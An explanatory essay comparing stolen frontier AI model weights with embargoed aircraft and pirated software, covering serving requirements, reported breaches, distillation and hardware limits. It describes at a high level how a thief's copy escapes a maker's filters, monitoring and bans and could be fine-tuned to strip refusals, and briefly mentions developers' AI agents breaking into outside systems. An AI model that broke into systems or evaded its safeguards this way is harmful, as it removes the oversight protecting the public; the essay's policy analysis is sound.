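# Stolen AI Model Weights Compared with Embargoed Aircraft and Pirated Software

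## What does it mean to run stolen AI model weights without their maker?

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this a very large number of times. The weights stay fixed when training ends, and anyone who copies those of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) has most of what the developer paid for.

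The company that builds a frontier model, its maker, normally runs it on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. A thief who ran stolen weights would become the model's operator and would have no help from the maker. Nobody has publicly documented a case of this with a frontier model, so people tend to compare it to aircraft that airlines and air forces kept flying under embargo and to software that people ran without paying for it. How useful these comparisons are depends on why the aircraft and software fared as they did and whether the same causes apply to model weights.

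### What an operator needs besides the weights

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes $y = f(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of other trained numbers called biases (usually counted among the weights), and $f$ is a simple fixed function. The next layer takes $y$ as its input. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

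The tables are useless without a description of how they fit together, including the number of layers, where each table belongs, and what $f$ is. The operator also needs the scheme that cuts text into fragments and numbers them, because a model trained with one scheme produces nonsense under another. Finally, the operator needs serving software to load the weights onto chips and handle requests. The maker of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, normally publishes the description and the scheme too, and volunteers write serving software for the model. A thief who copied a closed model might find weights in a private format, laid out for a private serving program. That is probably a modest obstacle for a company that trains its own models and a much bigger one for a criminal gang.

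A thief running a stolen model on a public serving program could install security patches for that program like anyone else, because the patches replace program code and don't change the weights. In November 2026, for example, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers, through a flaw in the open-source serving program SGLang. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), NEAR AI patched the flaw on all its inference servers.

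Chips are the expensive part of running stolen weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.5 terabytes. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes it as accessible mainly to organisations with a lot of inference hardware, though it also mentions developers who ran the model on clusters of consumer graphics cards. An AI chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds roughly an eighth of the file, so the model needs at least about eight such chips, before counting the working memory for each request. Eight chips fit in one well-equipped server, which a mid-sized company could afford, but serving thousands of users at once takes far more. The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so Kimi K3 is only a rough guide to the hardware a thief would need to run one of them.

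Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adjust its weights, usually with a small fraction of the data and computing that the original training took. Some makers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which they see the training data and can refuse the job, but a thief can fine-tune the model without that oversight.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the safeguards trained into the model but not the ones that run on the maker's servers. Makers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. These refusals are stored in the same numbers as the model's abilities, so the thief copies both and must either accept the refusals or try to remove them. The external safeguards are the filters that screen requests and answers, the staff and programs that watch for misuse, and the account controls that let a maker ban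 a customer. None of these apply to a copy running on someone else's machine.

### Why aircraft and software

Embargoed aircraft and pirated software are both orphaned technology, meaning technology used without its maker's support, whether that support was cut off or never available. Examples include Iran's American-built F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution and unlicensed copies of Windows.

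Like pirated software, stolen weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy. But running a frontier model takes scarce equipment and skilled staff, which makes the operator more like an airline than like someone using a pirated word processor. People who already think a stolen model would slowly become useless therefore compare it to embargoed aircraft, while those who think it would spread everywhere compare it to pirated software.

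An air force that loses its supplier has usually had years of that supplier's manuals, training and spare parts. Whoever steals weights has had no such support, and has to use the files and whatever else came with them to work out what the maker's engineers knew.

### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by international experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 after the company had shared them with researchers, but that differs from a break-in because the leaker had permission to hold the files.

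Little had changed by the start of October 2026. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights, and for an account of their defences. He wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI at a click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Alper's Reuters story on the letters, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases of weight theft are known. This is looser than "none confirmed", but the two are consistent if the few cases are leaks or unverified reports. Alper also defines weights as the exact parameters together with the code that lets a model work,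 so by her definition a thief who took only the parameters would not have all of the weights.

An incident closer to the feared event came to light weeks later. On 6 October, Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. It first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. But on 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Unit 42, it reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

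It is hard to judge how much this amounts to. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's text, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) both tie the incomplete models to the early-October break-in. The business magazine Inc. Russia instead lists model weights under a second intrusion, on 24 October, when attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The company's wording favours the first account, since it mentions the incomplete models in a correction to the first bulletin. "Incomplete" is also ambiguous. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary, translates it as "unfinished", which suggests models partway through training. Those would still run, but less well. If the attackers instead got only some of a model's files, they probably have nothing that works,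 because each layer needs the output of the one before it.

None of these accounts lists a frontier developer's model among the losses. Fireworks' business is open models, so the files were most likely customers' fine-tuned versions of weights that anyone can download, and only the customers' adjustments would be secret. This is an inference from what the company sells, and its investigation was still open in mid-November. If it is right, someone did reach private weights in the autumn of 2026, but there is still no public example of the event Khanna described.

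The attackers apparently wanted access to AI models rather than the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks blames a financially motivated group and places the attack in a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a firm's paid access to AI models and resell it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access. Weight theft is different because nobody can revoke a copied file, whereas a stolen key works only while the provider accepts it, and the model stays on the provider's servers behind its external safeguards.

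The lack of any confirmed theft of a frontier model is somewhat reassuring, since the large developers have recently disclosed other embarrassing incidents, including break-ins by their own AI agents into outside systems. But a spy agency that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. Even with outside investigators at work, Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then acknowledged about a month later that access had occurred.

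### Distillation is a different thing

Much of the public argument about "stolen" AI concerns distillation, which takes no weights. The distiller sends many prompts to someone else's model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. In the simplest version, it adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student assigns to that answer. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, and its size and design often do too.

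Distillation is ordinary in AI development when the distiller has permission. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, on a congressional inquiry that opened in the spring of 2026, rightly directs the complaint at fraudulent accounts, evasion of access controls and breaches of the provider's terms. In September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six firms based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, goes further and finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models. How much of that progress distillation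 explains is harder to establish than the fact that distillation happened. The committees drew partly on classified briefings, so outsiders can check only some of their evidence.

In the comparison with aircraft and software, a distiller counts as a maker. It has its own training data, its own code and engineers who know how the student model was built, and it can train a better version next year. It doesn't have the teacher model, however. The student learns only from the teacher's answers and may lack its safeguards, which is one of the lawmakers' complaints. A thief of weights has the exact model, including its trained-in safeguards, but may have no idea how it was built. Evidence that distillation is common is therefore of very little use in judging how well an operator would manage with stolen weights.

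### Testing an analogy by its causes

A useful way to compare stolen weights with an older technology is to take an outcome in the old case, such as a fleet shrinking over the years without its supplier, find what caused it, and check whether that cause is present for weights. Comparisons between technologies usually go wrong by listing resemblances instead. The old case gives some reason to expect the same outcome only if the cause is present. A different cause could still produce a similar result, but it needs its own evidence. Most outcomes have several causes, and each needs checking separately. For example, a shortage of either spare parts or trained mechanics can ground an aircraft, and a model might be exposed to only one of these problems.

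*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews about forty scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from the early governance of a new technology to arms control and domestic safety rules. It acknowledges the standard criticism that the two technologies differ a great deal, but defends the analogy because nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against approaches that failed and widen the range of policies people are willing to consider. That defence is sound for those uses, since none of them requires AI to behave like uranium. Using the analogy to forecast what happens after a theft, however, does require the relevant part of nuclear history to work the same way for weights.

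Nuclear inspectors have a fair chance of noticing a theft because they can measure the stock and find that material is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' declared stocks and treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would find nothing wrong. The maker may catch the copying in its network logs, but that is a different mechanism, and the record of nuclear inspections is no guide to how well it works.

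Counting works better for hardware, because AI chips are physical objects, few companies make the advanced ones, and a diverted chip is missing from where it should be. A government might learn something about who could run a stolen frontier model by counting chips, much as inspectors learn from counting plutonium. But a model like Kimi K3 can run on as few as about eight chips, so a small operator could go undetected.

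## What happened to embargoed aircraft and pirated software without maker support?

Embargoed aircraft and pirated software have both given their operators more trouble than supported versions, for different reasons. Aircraft have metal parts that wear out, and most of the people who know how to repair an aircraft work for its maker or for repair shops the maker has approved. Software does not wear out, but pirated copies went wrong because somebody had tampered with them before the user got them, or because nobody installed the fixes for faults found later.

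### How a maker keeps an aircraft airworthy

Some aircraft parts have a fixed life. Each flight heats and stretches the spinning disks that hold an engine's blades, then lets them cool, so small cracks form and grow. A disk that breaks at full speed can burst through the engine's casing into the cabin or a fuel tank. The engine's maker therefore uses tests and calculations to work out how many flights a disk can safely make, and mechanics must scrap it at that number even if it looks perfect. Each of these "life-limited parts" has papers recording its flights. A disk without papers is close to worthless because nobody can tell how many flights it has left.

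Most other parts stay on the aircraft as long as they pass inspection. According to Odessa Journal, airlines carry out a C check every 18 to 24 months and a deeper D check, in which mechanics take much of the aircraft apart, every six to twelve years. An airline with good mechanics can do the lighter inspections itself, but airlines often use specialist shops abroad for engines and the heaviest checks.

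A mechanic who finds a crack near a rivet can look up the largest crack that is safe to leave, and how to repair larger ones, in the maker's repair manual. If the manual doesn't cover the damage, the maker's engineers can use the original stress calculations to design a repair for that particular aircraft. An airline that loses the maker's support keeps its manuals but gets no revisions and can't ask those engineers for help.

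Makers also deal with defects discovered after aircraft leave the factory. Airlines worldwide send the maker fault reports, and with thousands of them the maker can spot a pattern that a single airline might mistake for bad luck. The maker works out a remedy, and the aviation regulator then issues an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline. The American regulator publishes its directives online, so an embargoed airline can usually read them, but it often lacks the replacement part or a shop able to do the work.

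By November 2024, Russia's S7 Airlines had parked 31 of its 39 A320neo and A321neo aircraft, its newest jets. All were between three and seven years old, so ordinary ageing does not explain the groundings. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025) reports that RTX, which owns the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, found a "rare condition" in the metal of certain engine parts and required early removals and inspections. The Moscow Times' *Foreign Airlines Offer to Operate Grounded Airbus Jets for Russia* (2025) adds that the defect could cause tiny cracks and that sanctions kept the jets from getting maintenance or repairs.

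S7 parked the jets partly by choice. Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions* (2024) relays four anonymous sources from the business newspaper Kommersant. Two said that S7 was saving the engines for the next busy season, and the other two said that the engines on more than 20 of the jets had reached the end of their operational life. Either way, S7 had limited flying time left in those engines and no legal way to get more.

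### Iran's F-14s since 1979

The Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, an American naval fighter then among the world's best, and had received 79 by the 1979 revolution (Jennings, *US ‘Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*). The sale included ten years of spare parts, a maintenance package and pilot training (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga*, 2026). After the revolution the American technicians left, and President Carter then imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

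After the revolution, Iran's air force seems to have run short of skilled people before it ran short of parts. CIA's *Iran* estimated that the air force was flying perhaps 10 to 20 per cent as much as before. It also found that Iran had more, and more experienced, pilots and technicians for its older F-4 and F-5 fighters, mainly because those types had been in the country for over ten years. Iran had received its F-14s only a few years earlier, with a large stock of parts, so a parts shortage is unlikely to explain the trouble at that stage. The new regime had also purged some of the American-trained crews, so the embargo was not the only cause of the shortage of skilled people.

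After Iraq invaded in September 1980, the Iranian regime changed its mind about the aircraft. Farzin Nadimi, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told NPR that the Iranians quickly got the F-14s fully operational and brought purged pilots back as instructors. Some estimates credit the F-14s with shooting down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft. But crews flew very long patrols, used up parts quickly and fired almost all of their long-range Phoenix missiles.

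Nadimi estimates that 20 to 30 F-14s could fly during the war. The CIA gave a lower figure in a September 1984 report, which The Space Review describes. It counted 76 F-14s at the start of the war and six lost in combat, and judged only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 operational. The two estimates may cover different years or use different definitions of "operational". Even by Nadimi's estimate, well over half the fleet was out of action, and by the CIA's count, combat losses explain little of that.

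Enemy fire mattered much more for the air force as a whole. The CIA estimated that Iran had 65 to 80 fully operational fighters, down from more than 400 under the Shah. Iran had lost nearly 200 in combat, and almost as many were grounded for lack of spare parts and other maintenance. The agency thought American restrictions on parts had played a key role. Attributing the whole decline to lost support would overstate its effect roughly twofold.

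Iran kept some of its American-built aircraft flying mainly by stripping others for parts. Each flying F-14 relied on parts from several grounded aircraft, known as "hangar queens." At one point in the war, the number of operational American-built aircraft even rose, and the CIA did not know why. CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* gives two possible explanations, either that the Iranians had become better at stripping derelict aircraft or that they were flying more marginal ones. If the second is right, the count rose because Iran had lowered its standard for fitness to fly.

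Iran filled some of the gaps by smuggling parts through brokers and front companies, and American police made arrests for decades. In 1985 they arrested eight people over allegations that F-14 parts had gone to Iran from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, and in 1998 an Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to trying to smuggle parts and was sentenced to five years in prison. This supply existed only because the US Navy still flew the F-14 and kept parts in its stores. When the Navy retired the F-14 in 2006, the Pentagon had the aircraft shredded, instead of parking them in the desert as usual, to keep parts from reaching Iran.

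Iranian engineers also copied and manufactured some key components in what the government called a "self-sufficiency jihad". They adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, to fire from aircraft, but Iran does not seem to have been able to make a true copy of the Phoenix missile during the war.

Tom Cooper, an analyst of Middle Eastern air forces, believes that about ten of Iran's F-14s were operational when the war of 2026 began. The CIA estimated 10 to 15 in 1984, which suggests that the operational fleet collapsed within about five years and then stayed nearly level for more than forty. The comparison is rough because the estimates used different methods, but a small fleet could plausibly last that long if it flew little and had dozens of other F-14s to strip for parts.

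Israeli airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 ‘Persian Tomcats’ Obliterated In Israeli Airstrike* describes Israeli footage of a strike on two F-14s in Tehran. On 8 March 2026 Israel announced an attack on the base at Isfahan, where all the remaining aircraft were believed to be based, according to The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026). Cooper says that some of the targets in the Israeli footage were wooden decoys. Jennings takes an American bill of April 2026 as a hint that no F-14s survived in Iran. The bill would let a museum commission restore one F-14 to flight.

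### Western airliners in Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions stopped the sale of parts for Boeing and Airbus aircraft and forced leasing companies to end Russian leases on more than 500 aircraft. Russia said foreign authorities had seized 78 of these abroad. It kept the rest, well over 400, and passed a law to put them on its own register (Euronews, 2022). The latest count, in UA.NEWS's *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*, is 407 foreign-leased aircraft still in Russia. Airlines have settled with the owners of 202 of them. The government plans to extend the airlines' right to keep the aircraft to the end of 2028. Its decree also lets airlines maintain them to Russian standards, without original parts or the makers' approval, according to www1.ru (2025).

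Early expectations of a quick collapse were wrong. In April 2022 Russia's own transport ministry drafted a plan that assumed airlines would strip up to a third of the fleet and still keep at least 70 per cent of foreign aircraft in operation, as Interfax's *Russian aviation strategy to 2030 anticipates drop in traffic* (2022) relates. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is hardly neutral, predicted in October 2025 that Russia's civil fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). The ministry's forecast has held up much better so far. In June 2026 Kommersant counted aircraft at the eleven largest airlines, which carry over 90 per cent of Russian passengers. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) and CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft*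 (2026) both relay the results:

| Airline | Aircraft | Not flying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 673 | 130 | 19% |
| Aeroflot group (state-owned) | 349 | 37 | 11% |
| Pobeda, part of the Aeroflot group | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All airlines outside the group | 322 | 93 | 29% |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% |

In both reports, the figures for the Aeroflot group and the other airlines add up to 671, two short of the total. CargoForwarder Global blames all 130 groundings on missing Western parts, tools and instruments. That is too strong, because it also says that 10 per cent of a fleet is normally in maintenance during the summer. Ten per cent of 673 is about 67 aircraft, so about 63 groundings are above the normal level, nearly all of them outside the Aeroflot group. Experts consulted by Kommersant thought the result was not bad for an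 industry nearly five years into sanctions.

Some of the difference between airlines comes from the types of aircraft they fly. Airlines with more of the newer Western models have had the most trouble getting engines, parts and maintenance, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). S7 has faulty Pratt & Whitney engines that need overhauls abroad. Pobeda flies only the Boeing 737, one of the most common airliners in the world, so parts are probably much easier to find through middlemen.

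Russian airlines rely heavily on stripping aircraft for parts, as Iran did. Reuters sources called such an aircraft a "Christmas tree" and said Aeroflot was taking apart an Airbus A350 and a Russian-made Superjet, according to AviTrader. The Russian government legalized the practice in 2023. Aeroflot also arranged to get eight Boeings from the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr solely to dismantle them, a deal that smaller competitors may not have been able to make.

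Other parts come through the Gulf states, Turkey and Azerbaijan, or from independent manufacturers with a licence to make substitutes. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told DW that leaky sanctions and existing stocks of parts were among the reasons the Russian fleet survived. He said cuts to flight schedules had also helped, because airlines could take apart aircraft they no longer needed for parts. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian carriers, so many aircraft had nowhere to fly.

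After about five years under embargo, Iran could fly perhaps a fifth of its F-14s, while Russia's largest airlines can still fly four fifths of their aircraft after a similar period. Iran was using its F-14s in a war, but the parts market probably explains some of the difference too. The only other country that flew the F-14 was the United States, which imposed the embargo. Thousands of Boeings and Airbuses fly all over the world, so a buyer in a third country can usually get parts for them.

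The harm to Russia has still grown. According to Odessa Journal, the head of the aviation regulator said airlines took 58 aircraft out of service in 2024, after accidents or because they could not repair them. Analysts expect airlines to retire Western jets faster in 2027, as certified parts reach the end of their lives. One would expect this when airlines strip aircraft for parts, because a donor aircraft's disks have also used up some of their permitted flights.

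Russian factories have not replaced the losses. According to *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, they had delivered only one of the 15 airliners due in 2025. In October 2026, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* reported that Moscow had asked for Vietnamese aircraft with crews and maintenance. Any such aircraft would be Boeings or Airbuses, so a Vietnamese airline that agreed would risk American sanctions.

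### Two ways pirated software gets infected

Someone who wants to give away a commercial program has to defeat its licence check, either by altering the program or by supplying a small tool that makes false licence keys. Users then run a stranger's code, usually with administrator rights because installers need them, and the instructions often tell them to switch off their antivirus program first. A dishonest supplier can include malware that infects the computer from the first day, however good the maker's later support would have been.

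A pirated copy that is clean when installed can also be infected later if it isn't updated. Software makers keep publishing updates to fix security flaws. Attackers can compare an updated file with the old one to find the flaw, then use it against computers that lack the update. For years, Microsoft let unlicensed copies of Windows install critical security updates, but many users turned updates off because they feared that Microsoft would detect the copy.

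Biplab Sikdar of the National University of Singapore led the best-known direct test of pirated copies, *Cybersecurity Risks from Non-Genuine Software* (2017), which Microsoft commissioned. His team bought 90 new computers and 165 software discs in eight Asian countries from sellers known to deal in pirated software, and downloaded another 203 pirated programs. They scanned everything with several antivirus products and found malware on 92 per cent of the computers, 61 per cent of the discs and 34 per cent of the downloads.

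None of these products came from the maker, yet the infection rate varied almost threefold between them, so the supplier evidently mattered a great deal. Clean pirated copies were not hard to find among the downloads. The figures have weaknesses, though. The team did not buy licensed computers from similar shops for comparison, so some of the infections may have come from careless shopkeepers. Antivirus products tend to flag licence-breaking tools even when they are harmless. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in the result.

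For the second route, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared 62 countries' infections with Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Infected computers tried to contact a changing list of internet addresses for orders. Security researchers had taken over those addresses, so they could record the infected machines that made contact. The paper used about six years of these records to estimate how many infections each country had for its size, how high the number rose, and how fast it fell.

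The study found that the use of unlicensed software and a country's level of computer and network development explained much of the difference in infection rates between countries. National clean-up centres had no visible effect, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years on. This is good evidence that countries with more piracy also had more infection, but the effects of piracy and low development are hard to separate, because countries with a lot of piracy tend to be poorer, with older computers and fewer people to maintain them. The piracy rates were also estimates by a software industry group. And because the study compared countries rather than individual computers, it doesn't show whether the computers running pirated software were the infected ones.

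### Lost support or a weak operator?

Operators without support differ from operators with support in other ways, and those differences cause failures too. Suppose that an operator would have a failure rate $F_1$ without support and $F_0$ with it. Comparing a group $U$ without support to a group $S$ with support gives

$$E[F_1 \mid U] - E[F_0 \mid S] = E[F_1 - F_0 \mid U] + \big(E[F_0 \mid U] - E[F_0 \mid S]\big)$$

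where $E$ means the average over the group named after the bar. The first term on the right is the effect of losing support. The second is the gap that would exist even if everybody had support, because one group is poorer, worse trained or more careless. A raw comparison of accident or infection rates contains both, and nothing in the two rates alone separates them.

Counts of Russian aviation incidents differ widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian news outlet, counted more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The count came from an online channel that monitors incidents, so some of the rise could reflect closer monitoring. The German safety company JACDEC, which covers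 civilian aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tons or have at least 19 seats, found an average of 66 minor and serious incidents a year since 2022, and more than 60 in 2025 by October. Benson (2025), in *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?*, calls the increase since 2022 unmistakable, though JACDEC's chief executive attributed part of it to more open sources.

Russia has not seen a rise in crashes since its airlines lost maker support. JACDEC's figures for destroyed aircraft have stayed fairly steady, and deaths have averaged about 30 a year over the past decade. The average was 71 between 2000 and 2010, when Russian airlines could buy whatever parts they could afford. The regional accident investigator counted 31 accidents across its member states in 2025, down from 46 in 2024, though deaths rose from 65 to 77, according to the Russian state agency TASS. Russian regulators have a reason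 to play down the problem, and the head of one safety company has claimed that airline staff leave incidents unreported.

However, steady crash figures are weak evidence that support doesn't matter, because an airline can park an aircraft it can't maintain. Azur Air had 17 of its 23 aircraft on the ground after inspectors found serious engine problems. Losing support reduced the number of aircraft available, and the accident record looks better than it would if Azur had kept flying them. A fall in flying is not simply an effect of sanctions either, since drone attacks have repeatedly closed Moscow's airports, as Головне в Україні's *Сотні тисяч пасажирів і майже 280 обмежень* reports from Reuters data.

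The worst Russian crash of 2025 illustrates the difficulty. On 24 July an Angara Airlines Antonov An-24, built in 1976, crashed near Tynda in the Far East, killing all 48 people on board. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant, told Benson that sanctions had contributed to the accident, because airlines would otherwise have retired aircraft of that age. He also said many remote Siberian airports cannot take newer or larger jets, which suggests that some An-24s would have kept flying regardless. Investigators considered crew error the most likely cause.

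Angara was also poorly run. It had systematically falsified its maintenance logs, ignored airworthiness directives and used unqualified technicians, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia’s Civil Aviation in 2025*, a partisan Ukrainian source. Such an airline would have been dangerous even with full support from the maker, though perhaps less so, since support includes outsiders who notice bad records.

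Comparing operators that lost the same support gives some idea of how much the operator matters. In the summer of 2026, the Aeroflot group had 11 per cent of its aircraft out of service and the other large airlines had 29 per cent. Both groups were under the same sanctions, so sanctions alone cannot explain the 18-point gap. Differences in money, political backing, the age and type of aircraft, and access to donor aircraft could each contribute, and Kommersant's count does not separate their effects.

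Tracing a single failure from cause to effect avoids much of this problem. A defect in the metal of S7's jets led to an order for early inspection, but sanctions kept the airline from using the repair shop, so the aircraft couldn't fly. Even a very well-run airline would have been stuck at the same point. Few accidents or infections can be traced this clearly. Conficker, for example, spread mainly through a flaw with a known patch date, but it also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so it could infect a fully updated computer.

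## Do model weights wear out?

A model's weights are the same numbers after a billion requests, whereas an engine disk loses part of its permitted life on every flight. But the chips and serving software age, and the model's training data goes out of date. An operator without the maker's help has to deal with these problems alone.

### Keeping the file intact

A computer stores each weight as a short string of binary digits, usually 16 or fewer, so a copy can be perfect in a way that a replacement part never is. An operator can check a whole file with a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from every digit in it. With a good method such as SHA-256, two different files will practically never have the same checksum. If a file's checksum is the same in ten years as it is today, the model has not changed.

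A matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the operator first computed its checksum. Sites that host open-weight models publish checksums for them, but a thief would also have to steal the developer's checksum to be sure the weights were originally copied without errors.

Disks fail, and drive makers commonly quote about one unreadable spot for every $10^{15}$ bits read. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes come to about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so at that rate about one full read in 80 would hit an unreadable spot, and the operator would fetch the missing piece from a second copy. A drive big enough for the file is an ordinary consumer product, so keeping five copies in five places is easy. An operator could still lose every copy through carelessness, but the model won't get gradually worse in storage.

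### Software that ages without changing

In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that a program can become less useful without changing, because its usefulness depends on things outside it. He agreed that a program is a piece of mathematics and, like a correct theorem, does not decay. He said the first program he wrote, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it because people had come to expect instant responses and menus.

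Parnas also described how software ages when programmers change it without understanding its design. Each change makes it more confusing, until nobody understands it. Someone who keeps fine-tuning stolen weights without knowing how the maker trained them may run a similar risk, but can go back to the saved original.

### A chip shortage compared with a parts shortage

Stolen weights depend on chips roughly as Parnas's program depended on the Bendix. Chips wear out because heat strains the connections inside them, and the memory, fans and power supplies around them fail too. If, for illustration, a tenth of the chips failed each year, an operator who started with 16 and needed eight would have enough for about six years, since $16 \times 0.9^6 \approx 8.5$.

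The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As with aircraft parts, the restrictions are meant to keep buyers from getting equipment, and buyers turn to middlemen. A chip shortage, like a parts shortage, limits volume more than quality. An operator who loses 20 of 80 chips can answer about three quarters as many requests, and the answers are just as good.

The comparison is much weaker for replacement hardware. An F-14 needs F-14 parts, but weights can run on any chip with enough memory and suitable software, including chips from another manufacturer or chips designed after the theft. Kimi K3 would need only about four chips instead of eight if each had twice the memory. An operator with too few chips can round the weights to fewer digits, with some loss of quality, or keep part of the model in slower memory and wait longer for answers.

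An operator can also rent chips over the internet in a country that the controls don't cover, though this puts the stolen file on a stranger's machine, where someone might notice it. Export controls would therefore probably most hamper a government that wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of people, especially if its own AI developers needed the same scarce chips. They would do little to stop an operator who already had the one server they needed.

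### Running weights without the maker's code

A new chip is useful only if the serving software supports both the chip and the model's design. Volunteers would not add that support for a stolen closed model, and a thief who took only the weights would have to work out the design before adding support.

Part of the architecture is visible in the file. Commenters in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* point out that a weight file lists its tables with their sizes and usually their names. From these a skilled engineer can probably tell how many layers there are and how they connect. The fixed function $f$ in each layer has no weights, so the table sizes do not reveal it. The thief would have to guess it, run the model on ordinary text, and measure the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment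 that came next. A correct guess should give a much lower average than a wrong one.

How long this takes depends on whether the thief can test each guess separately. Suppose the maker chose 20 unusual yes-or-no design options. If each correct guess improves the output a little, about 20 tests settle them all. If the output stays nonsense until every guess is right, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations to search. One commenter estimated that the job would take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the maker had used. Another thought that a model might still work with the wrong function, so the thief could end up with an inferior version without realising it.

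These are guesses by people on a forum. The best evidence in the discussion is that getting Google's open-weight Gemma model to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even though outsiders had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. But several commenters thought that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal the code too. This seems right, since the code is much smaller than the weights and easier to smuggle out. The problem would then mostly affect thieves who got the weights without the code.

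Even with the full design, operators can get different results from identical weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference program, using the same chip, prompts and settings. The biggest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5 per cent with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with the serving program Ollama.

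That was an extreme case. Leaving out Ollama cuts the gap for that model to about five points, and in 13 of the 20 model-test pairings, the best and worst programs were less than five points apart. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to default settings, which an operator can correct, and to small rounding differences caused by shortcuts that speed up serving. The choice of program also changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points, so a model's trained-in safeguards may work less well, or better, on a thief's software than on the maker's.

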